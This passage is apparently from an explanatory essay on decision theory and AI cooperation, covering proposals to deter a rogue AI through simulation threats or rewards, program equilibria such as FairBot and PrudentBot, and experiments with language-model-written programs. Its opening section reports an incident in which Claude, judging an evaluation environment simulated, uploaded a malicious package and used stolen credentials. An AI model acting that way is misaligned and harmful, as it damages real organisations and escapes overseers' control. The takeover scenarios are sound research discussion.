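With more tests, a misaligned AI behaves better and is less likely to pass. If the developer would accept an AI that behaves well most of the time, she can commit to a more lenient rule, under which she almost always deploys the AI and it behaves well nearly 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that if she runs enough tests, she can still screen out misaligned systems that get imperfect clues about whether a task is real.

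An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may also become less careful. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* discusses an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude, during a cybersecurity evaluation, uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software. Claude had reasoned that the upload would be a real attack if the environment were real, but concluded that the environment must be simulated. It then interpreted signs of real systems as part of the simulation, and used credentials stolen from one organisation to get further into its network. In the model by Chen and colleagues, an AI that behaves badly in a test loses its chance of deployment, but Claude apparently expected no such consequence. Doubt about whether a situation is real deters an agent only if the agent expects somebody to act on what it does in the simulation.

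### Promising to simulate a rogue AI

In 2007 Nelson proposed using this doubt against an AI that had already escaped human control. *Message to Any Future AI* restates and extends the idea. People would promise now that if they ever build a friendly AI, it will simulate huge numbers of possible rogue AIs and shut down or punish those that harm humans. A young rogue AI could not be sure it was not one of the simulated ones. Sparing humanity might take only a millionth of its resources, so it would have reason not to risk shutdown or punishment.

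Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying, given the stakes. He listed several kinds of AI that it would not deter. One might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation, or might have a built-in assumption that it was not. Another might have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation, or aim never to let anyone manipulate it. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes building AI systems to assume that they are in a simulation, by analogy with evidence that psychopaths behave less antisocially when they believe that they are constantly monitored and that consequences are inevitable.

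A promise to punish is a threat, and an FDT agent refuses threats that others make only because they expect it to give in. An AI could also commit to ignoring simulators before considering who they might be, which would create another commitment race. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) therefore proposes rewarding the AI instead. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it would run many simulations of societies about to create AI. A simulated AI that took over but left the humans on Earth alone would receive ten real planets, while one that harmed them would get at most a server to run on. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be glad that it exists, partly so that the plan doesn't count as a threat.

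If an AI that wants as many planets as possible spares Earth, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. If it assigns probability *q* to being simulated, it should spare Earth when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/11. The AI has to commit to sparing humanity while it is still too undeveloped to tell whether its world is real.

Leaving Earth habitable might also delay the AI's expansion into space, which could lose it far more resources than one planet holds. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks humanity could give it more than that in return.

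### Whether humanity could pay enough

Matolcsi was answering Soares, who had argued that FDT gives no reason to expect a rogue AI to spare us. According to Matolcsi, Soares's earlier arguments applied to weaker plans. Humans with today's technology cannot build a convincing simulation, and nobody can get half the universe by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi's plan leaves the simulations to a far more advanced civilisation and asks for one planet in exchange for ten.

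Soares replied in the comments that the simulations contribute nothing. An AI that cares about the total number of planets would be equally satisfied if humanity ran one simulation and gave it ten million planets, or ran a million and gave it ten planets in each. Matolcsi agreed, but thought that the first AI to take over might not reason this way. For an AI that does, the plan is a trade between worlds where humanity succeeds and worlds where it fails. If humanity succeeds with probability *h* and then gives the AI *T* planets in total, the AI gains by sparing Earth when *h* × *T* is greater than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 10%, humanity has to give more than nine planets, and if *h* is one in a billion, it has to give about a billion.

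Soares suspected that *h* might be far smaller than that. People may be unsure whether humanity is on course to succeed, yet nearly every world that now resembles ours may turn out the same way. If fewer than about one in 2^75 of these worlds succeeded, the survivors could not obtain even one star for the rest by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi answered that chance events matter too much for the odds to be so extreme, and that if the odds were that extreme, one person's work on AI safety could hardly make a difference. Soares accepted that the odds improve if one includes worlds that diverged from ours decades ago. But people in those worlds would have many other doomed populations to rescue, and might not choose ours.

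The offer also has to be believable. Wei Dai objected that nothing people do today can bind their descendants, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi conceded that the promise is not binding, but thought that an adult might well honour it if the child had asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Another commenter argued that the AI would be just as unsure whether humans would keep their word, and that an even chance of payment might be enough. If the AI is offered ten planets in return for one, an even chance of payment raises the credence it needs that it is in a simulation from one eleventh to one sixth.

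Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humanity. If humanity succeeds 1% of the time, the AI would need about a tenth as many simulations as humanity to keep its younger self's credence in a human simulation below one eleventh. But if nothing in the AI's simulations depends on the young AI's choice, they reduce its chance of gaining ten planets and its chance of losing one by the same proportion, so it should still accept the deal. To change its decision, rival simulators would have to reward it for harming humans or for doing something incompatible with sparing them. Matolcsi thinks humanity could outbid a rogue AI, because some people would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not give up more than one to take it.

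Bushnaq also doubted that simulations could improve the weaker side's bargaining position. When two parties bargain to avoid a fight over resources, the likely loser can expect a share roughly proportional to its chance of winning. He saw no reason to assume that humanity's share would be enough for a billion years on Earth rather than one year. Matolcsi's case is strongest here if the AI really has to give up only one planet, since even a small chance of controlling the universe is worth much more than that.

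Matolcsi later offered Soares a bet, and while they were working out its terms, Soares withdrew two of his objections. He now agreed that the simulators could identify the AIs that actually arise well enough for their offers to matter. But he still thought the simulation was unnecessary, because anyone willing to pay could reveal themselves to the AI and buy the humans, or records of their minds, directly. The buyers might be aliens with their own purposes, so he expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant for the people they bought.

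## Programs that cooperate by running each other

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program, which reads the other program's code and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The players submitting the programs may be ordinary CDT agents. Row's choice of program causally affects Column's move, because Column's program reads Row's before it outputs anything. A CDT agent who would defect against her own twin can therefore have good reason to submit a program that cooperates. The cooperation comes from commitment in Schelling's sense, since the other player can see the program and its owner cannot change it afterwards. When Column bound itself to copy Row's move in the ordinary dilemma, Row had to move first, whereas programs let both players make their cooperation conditional on the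 other's at the same time.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that program games could describe AI agents with visible code, smart contracts, and institutions that follow public rules. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. By contrast, firms that trade shares by computer usually hide their code, because they have little to gain by cooperating when one trader's gain is mostly another's loss.

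### Cooperating only with an identical program

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), it appears in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). If Column submits this program, Row gets 3 by submitting the same one. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. The same holds for Column, so when both submit this program, neither gains by switching.

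*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. But Row cannot make her program defect without changing its text, and Column's program responds to that text.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least as much as she can guarantee herself however the others play (1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma). To reach any such outcome, the players agree on a set of programs. Each program compares the others' texts with the agreed ones. If they all match, it plays its part in the outcome. If one differs, it punishes the player who submitted it.

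Many of these outcomes are unequal. Suppose Row's program cooperates 60% of the time and Column's always cooperates, as long as both programs' texts are the agreed ones. Row then gets 3.4 on average and Column gets 1.8. Column would like to cooperate less, but any change to its program would make Row's program defect, and Column would get at most 1. Row's program could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would give Row 3.67 and Column exactly 1. If Row's program never cooperated, Column would get 0 by cooperating and would do better by defecting.

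The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by cooperating with a constant defector. If Row submits a program that enforces the 60% arrangement and Column submits one that enforces full cooperation by both, the texts don't match, so both programs defect. Players who can read each other's code therefore still face the bargaining problem that underlies commitment races. The renegotiating programs described earlier are one response to it.

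Even players who want the same outcome can fail to reach it if their programs are written differently. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports Howard's observation that adding spaces to a program's code makes it a different "type" of player, though spaces normally don't change what the program does. Adding a comment has the same effect, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but programmers who work separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to write identical programs by chance.

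An obvious fix is to cooperate with any program that behaves identically, even if its text differs, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore restrict players to simple decision trees, whose branches can depend on what the other player does. Another approach is to skip the comparison and run the opponent's program to see what it would do.

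### Copying a simulated opponent

The simplest such program runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies its move. This works well if only one player uses it. If Column submitted it first and let Row reply, Row would cooperate to make Column's program cooperate. But if both players submit it, the two programs run each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change. Let *e* now be a small probability, such as 1%. His program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, works as follows:

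1. With probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

If both players submit this program, each run has a chance *e* of ending the chain. Eventually one does, and the program at the end cooperates. Each earlier program then copies the move of the program it was running, back to the start of the chain. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate, even though each player runs a separate chain of simulations.

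These chains can be long. Let *N* be the average number of program runs in a chain, including the first. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − *e* it starts another chain with the same average length, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*e*. If *e* is 1%, an average of 99 simulations run before the program moves. Filan thought this wasteful, since two such programs keep calling each other without gaining any information. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result.

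A smaller *e* takes more computing time but loses less against an opponent that always defects. The program cooperates with such an opponent with probability *e*, so it gets 1 − *e* on average, compared with the 1 it would get by always defecting, while the opponent gets 1 + 3*e*.

To see when two of these programs are in equilibrium, suppose Column submits one and Row's program cooperates against it with probability *p*. Column's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and Row's expected payoff is

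3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] + (1 − *p*).

If Row raises *p* from 0 to 1, she gains 3(1 − *e*) because Column cooperates more, and loses 1 because she gives up the gain from defecting. Full cooperation is therefore her best reply when 3(1 − *e*) exceeds 1, which means *e* is below two thirds. At exactly two thirds she is indifferent, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. The joint simulation device in the previous section has the same threshold, since it sustains cooperation when it runs a further simulation more than one third of the time.

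| Chance of cooperating outright (*e*) | Average number of simulations | Program's payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 66.7% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

The program also discourages opponents from demanding an unequal share. Suppose Column uses it with *e* set to 1%, and Row's program cooperates with it only 60% of the time. Column's program then cooperates 60.4% of the time. On average, Row gets about 2.21, well below the 3 she would get by always cooperating, and Column gets about 2.20. The punishment grows in proportion to how often Row defects, so rare defections reduce both players' payoffs only slightly.

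An opponent cannot be written to cooperate when it is being simulated and defect when its move counts, because it receives the same input in both cases, like the charity programs in the previous section. Here that input is the text of the program it is playing against. A deterministic program produces the same output from the same input, and one that randomises has the same odds of cooperating each time. The remaining way to prevent a simulation from predicting the opponent's move is for the opponent to run forever, so the rules have to deal with programs that never finish, for example by counting them as defecting.

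Oesterheld compares his program, the ε-grounded FairBot, to *tit for tat*, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright at the deepest level of simulation, which corresponds to the first round, and copies the opponent's simulated move at every other level. A constant defector exploits tit for tat only in the first round and, similarly, exploits the program only when the program cooperates outright.

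The same construction works for other two-player games. It can turn any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. However, many useful strategies need a longer memory. *Grim trigger*, for example, cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

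Programmers need to agree on little for these programs to cooperate. The programs can differ in layout, wording, and the value of *e*. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that an ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with several programs that look for proofs about their opponents. However, the program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself defects against the FairBot, because their texts differ. The FairBot detects this by simulation and defects too, unless it happens to cooperate outright.

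### Games with three or more players

With three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others. Suppose it acts outright with probability *e* and otherwise runs two simulations, each of which may run two more. A run finishes if the program acts outright or if both simulations finish, so the chance *f* that it ever finishes satisfies *f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*². When *e* is below one half, simulations tend to start faster than they finish, and the relevant solution is *f* = *e*/(1 − *e*). If *e* is 10%, a run has only about an 11% chance of finishing.

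In some games, programs can sustain cooperation when each simulates only one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show this for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either adds 1 to everyone's payoff or keeps 2 for herself. A player who sees a defection doesn't need to know who defected first, because she can respond by defecting, which hurts both of the others.

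But sometimes the punishment has to fall on one player. In another example, Bob and Carol can each either give all three players 3 or keep 8, and Alice can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Bob gains 5 by defecting. He loses 3 if Carol defects in response and another 3 if Alice takes it from him, so both punishments are needed to deter him. Alice therefore has to punish whoever defected first. If she runs one simulation and sees Bob defect, he may have defected first, or he may have been responding to a simulation in which Carol defected.

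Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program starts with a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its "time step" is how many of them come before the first one below *e*. If the time step is zero, the program moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on. Programs that receive a shortened list are at an earlier time step, so the simulations always end.

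A program can now see what every player did at every earlier step, much as a player in a repeated game can see the previous rounds, so Alice can tell who defected first. Bob gains 5 by defecting, and if Alice and Carol each detect his defection with probability 1 − *e*, he loses 6(1 − *e*) on average. Cooperation is an equilibrium if *e* is below one sixth.

If the programs run every simulation from scratch, the average running time is infinite when *e* is small, even though each game eventually ends. But many of the simulations are identical, so a program that stores and reuses its results finishes in a reasonable time on average.

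### What shared random numbers make possible

The results depend on whether the programs start with the same list of random numbers. If a public source gives every program the same list, they all have the same time step and their simulations agree. The programs then reproduce the joint simulation device of the previous section, including its match with repeated games, without anyone having to build the device.

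Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem of the same kind for these programs. It holds for any number of players if *e* is small enough. The programs can also use the shared numbers as a public lottery, for example to decide who receives a larger share.

This requires more coordination than the two-player program. The match with repeated games holds only if the players use the same source of random numbers and the same *e*, although the programs still finish if their values differ. The players also have to punish anyone whose program uses private random numbers, because nobody can predict the result from the shared list. Filan doubted that independent programmers would agree on this rule, since a player might feel entitled to use her own random numbers. Oesterheld accepted that the rule could be relaxed in games where private randomness does no harm.

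If each program has only its own private list, simulation can no longer sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they share honestly, each gets 10. A pirate who steals gets 14, and the honest pirates get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer cannot stop a thief, but two can enforce an equal split that leaves every pirate with 9.

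Honest sharing would be stable if the other two pirates could be sure of hiring lawyers together whenever the first one was going to steal. But suppose the first pirate's program uses a private random number to steal with probability three quarters. The other two each simulate it with separate random numbers, so each sees a theft at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other. They therefore hire lawyers together at most 9/16 of the time. Even then, the first pirate may or may not be stealing, because their simulations do not reveal his actual draw. Cooper and colleagues calculate that he gets at least 10.75 on average, or at least 10.66 if the others respond by stealing instead. Both figures are above the 10 he would get by sharing.

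Running the thief's program many times would normally expose him. He avoids this by choosing a random number that stays the same in every simulation a given opponent runs, so that opponent sees him steal either every time or never. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain honest sharing in this game. Programs that compare the text of each other's code can sustain it, because both honest pirates would notice any change to the first pirate's code and hire lawyers.

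Private lists are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, and so is the one Alice, Bob and Carol play. The pirates' game is not, because one lawyer is useful only if somebody else hires another.

Players can sometimes do better by using different programs. Suppose Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. Money sent to Bob doubles to $6, and he can keep it all or return $4. If Bob's program always returns $4 and Alice's sends the money without simulating his, Bob would gain by switching to a program that keeps everything. If Alice's program instead runs Bob's once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, Bob can still gain by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Alice then sends the money 75% of the time, and Bob averages $3 when she does, so he averages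 $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if he always returned $4.

Alice can prevent this by running Bob's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if the program is fair both times. A program that is greedy a quarter of the time passes both tests only 56% of the time, and Bob gets about $1.69. He gains nothing however often his program is greedy. This works because Bob's program doesn't simulate Alice's, so she can run it as often as she likes. The time-step programs cannot sustain this outcome without shared random numbers.

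### Opponents that always cooperate

An ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Filan considered this a flaw. A program that treats everything harmless as a partner would have reason to cooperate with a rock or a water bottle, and people do enter naive programs in tournaments. In one tournament Filan took part in, many entries merely searched the opponent's code for a phrase promising cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which the winning program contained such a phrase and defected anyway.

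Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with a constant cooperator is a flaw. Someone who understands program games might deliberately choose at random among several programs, including a constant cooperator. A second program would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with the constant cooperator, a third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who exploits the constant cooperator gains 1 when she meets it, but the second program defects against her, so she gets at most 1 instead of 3 when she meets that one. Exploiting the constant cooperator can therefore benefit her only if she is more than twice as likely to meet it as the second program.

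The right policy depends on who wrote the opponent's program. If that program was probably written quickly by someone who gave it little thought, a program should try to exploit it. If an expert wrote it, any apparent naivety may be a deliberate test. The designer could build this judgement into the program, but then two programs designed to cooperate might assess each other differently.

It is also hard to identify a program that always cooperates by running it. The program running the simulation needs to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if it were defected against, but the simulation shows only how the opponent responds to the program as it is. A player in a repeated game can test this by defecting once. In a one-shot program game, she would have to run the opponent against a different program, and the opponent might respond to the difference in the code. Some proof-based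 programs instead check how the opponent treats a program that always defects, and defect against the opponent if it cooperates even then.

### Programs written by language models

For decades, research on program games relied almost entirely on programs that theorists wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs and write their own. The first test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public code library. The models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked these predictions by running the strategies.

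A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the researchers also tested versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and versions with every name replaced by a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
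| DeepSeek-V3, with written reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, with written reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, with written reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, without written reasoning | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models were following the logic of the code. They were worse at predicting strategies that involve random choices than deterministic ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

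In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with access to the other's code. Before writing the next program, an agent could read the opponent's previous one and see how the earlier games had gone. Each match was repeated ten times. The experiment also used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of her own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour.

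Each agent had one of three instructions, which were to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent (the cooperative agents), or to use deception where it helped (the deceptive agents). All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. By its classification, cooperative agents relied mostly on defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints regularly.

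The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. This weakens the experiment as a test of program equilibrium, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the code is secret. The programs' ability to read each other may therefore have contributed little to the cooperation. A one-shot game, which has no past moves to respond to, would be a stricter test.

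Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model how a mixed population would evolve if the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over from any starting mixture. A program equilibrium requires that nobody could gain by submitting a different program, and the model does not show this because it included only these three types.

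In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), two agents took turns using a language model to rewrite their programs after reading each other's code. The model also received error messages and game results to help it improve the programs. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, where both players always received the same payoff and so had no temptation to defect. In a harder task, where both had to collect food together on a grid, their performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. The finished programs did not read the opponent's code during play, because the model had already taken that code into account when writing them.

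## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

An ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent to find out what it will do. A program can instead read its opponent's code and look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. The simplest such program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two of these programs cooperate with each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) reproduces his proof and calls the program *FairBot*.

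FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program as a number, which turns statements about what programs do into statements about numbers. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because its cooperation is easy to prove, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

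Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, so it never gets 0, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoff for cooperating with a defector.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This holds even for a version of the program that eventually stops searching. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what two programs of this version would do. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

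The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □*P* mean that *P* has a proof in some system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let ⊢ mean that the system proves what follows. If the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself:

If ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove □*P* → *P* only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would have proved its own consistency, but by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

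Now let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The programs' code guarantees that

□*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.

A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each, so

□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).

Peano arithmetic can prove this last line from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove "*A* and *B*". Both searches find a proof, so both programs cooperate.

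This argument uses only the fact that the programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they do. It doesn't assume that they cooperate. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can then also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
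2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they do. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so the first two steps have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

Neither player gains by replacing her FairBot. If Row submits a program that defects, Column's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so Row gets 1 instead of 3. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use incompatible axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include a common system that can carry out the argument above. For example, one can assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent.

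In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch uses this result to challenge causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their choices at the same moment. Changing what one computer prints would not affect the other, so on a purely causal analysis, the first program would do better by printing "defect". But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, because the FairBot's proof depends on what its opponent's code outputs, much as a forecast depends on an agent's decision function.

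### PrudentBot

Like the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with a constant cooperator. Barasz and colleagues think it should defect against one. They imagine someone with a cold who wonders whether she should infect her friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Nobody would feel obliged to do this, because the virus's behaviour doesn't depend on hers.

Their alternative, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a constant defector. A constant cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. PrudentBot is also unexploitable.

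PrudentBot runs its second test with an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires the extra axiom, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program bases its choice only on what it can prove about its opponent's response to itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, as a constant cooperator does. The program cannot distinguish them, so it cooperates with both.

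No program does best against every opponent. Someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except PrudentBot, or one that cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally.

### Limits on the length of a proof

The FairBot described so far could not run on a real computer, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. A practical version checks every text of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them is the proof it needs. If *k* were ten, it would defect even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof would be longer than that.

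Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate when the length of their proofs is limited, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs. They cooperate even though a limit seems to strengthen the case for expecting them to defect, since a proof that one program proves that the other proves something, and so on forever, would exceed any limit.

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. Their code guarantees that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The bounded theorem implies that *p*(*k*) is then provable for every *k* above some threshold. A single fixed-length proof covers all of these limits, and applying it to a particular *k* only requires adding a few lines that write out *k*. Even a limit of a billion takes only ten digits, so the limit grows much faster than the proof, and the proof fits within the limit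 once *k* is large enough.

The theorem shows that a high enough limit exists but does not give its value. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are high enough. They can also have quite different code, if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

### Programs that look for proofs of defection

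Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider FairBot's mirror image, *CUPOD* ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Two CUPODs with high limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

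Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they become more transparent, each may predict that the other will defect, and both may defect as a result. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider adopting policies more like FairBot's before revealing their inner workings.

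Specialists can also misjudge how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the program defects against everyone if its proof-search limit is high enough. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the program's defection would make the statement true whatever the opponent did. A proof of the statement would also make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The proof therefore gives no information about how the opponent would respond to cooperation.

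### FairBot against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. A natural argument for the conjecture assumes that the proof checker treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, which it may not. The argument is that mirror-image programs must make opposite choices, and that FairBot must be the one that defects because it cannot be exploited. But if a proof about one action were longer than the matching proof about the other, one program's search might succeed while the other's failed.

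Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system that is exactly symmetric between the two actions. It represents the actions by two constants, and an axiom states that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is its number of symbols. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length.

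FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot defects against it. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each statement into the other, so if the programs have the same search limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though FairBot had proved that CUPOD would cooperate. That is impossible, because the proof system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and by default FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever their shared limit is.

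Both programs searched for proofs of true statements, but neither statement has a proof short enough to find. The table gives the payoffs when all limits are high, with the row program's payoff first.

| | Constant cooperator | Constant defector | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| CUPOD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, while agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Because Lean checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to check that the ten basic definitions describe the intended programs and proof system.

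About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the added length grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a looser limit, which is still tight enough to show that two FairBots cooperate.

They also tried to work out every pairing among twelve programs, including each program against itself, and settled 69 of the 78. The other nine depend on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search fails. Such a proof can be longer than the search allows. For example, a program might look for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, but any proof that it defects is longer than its search allows.

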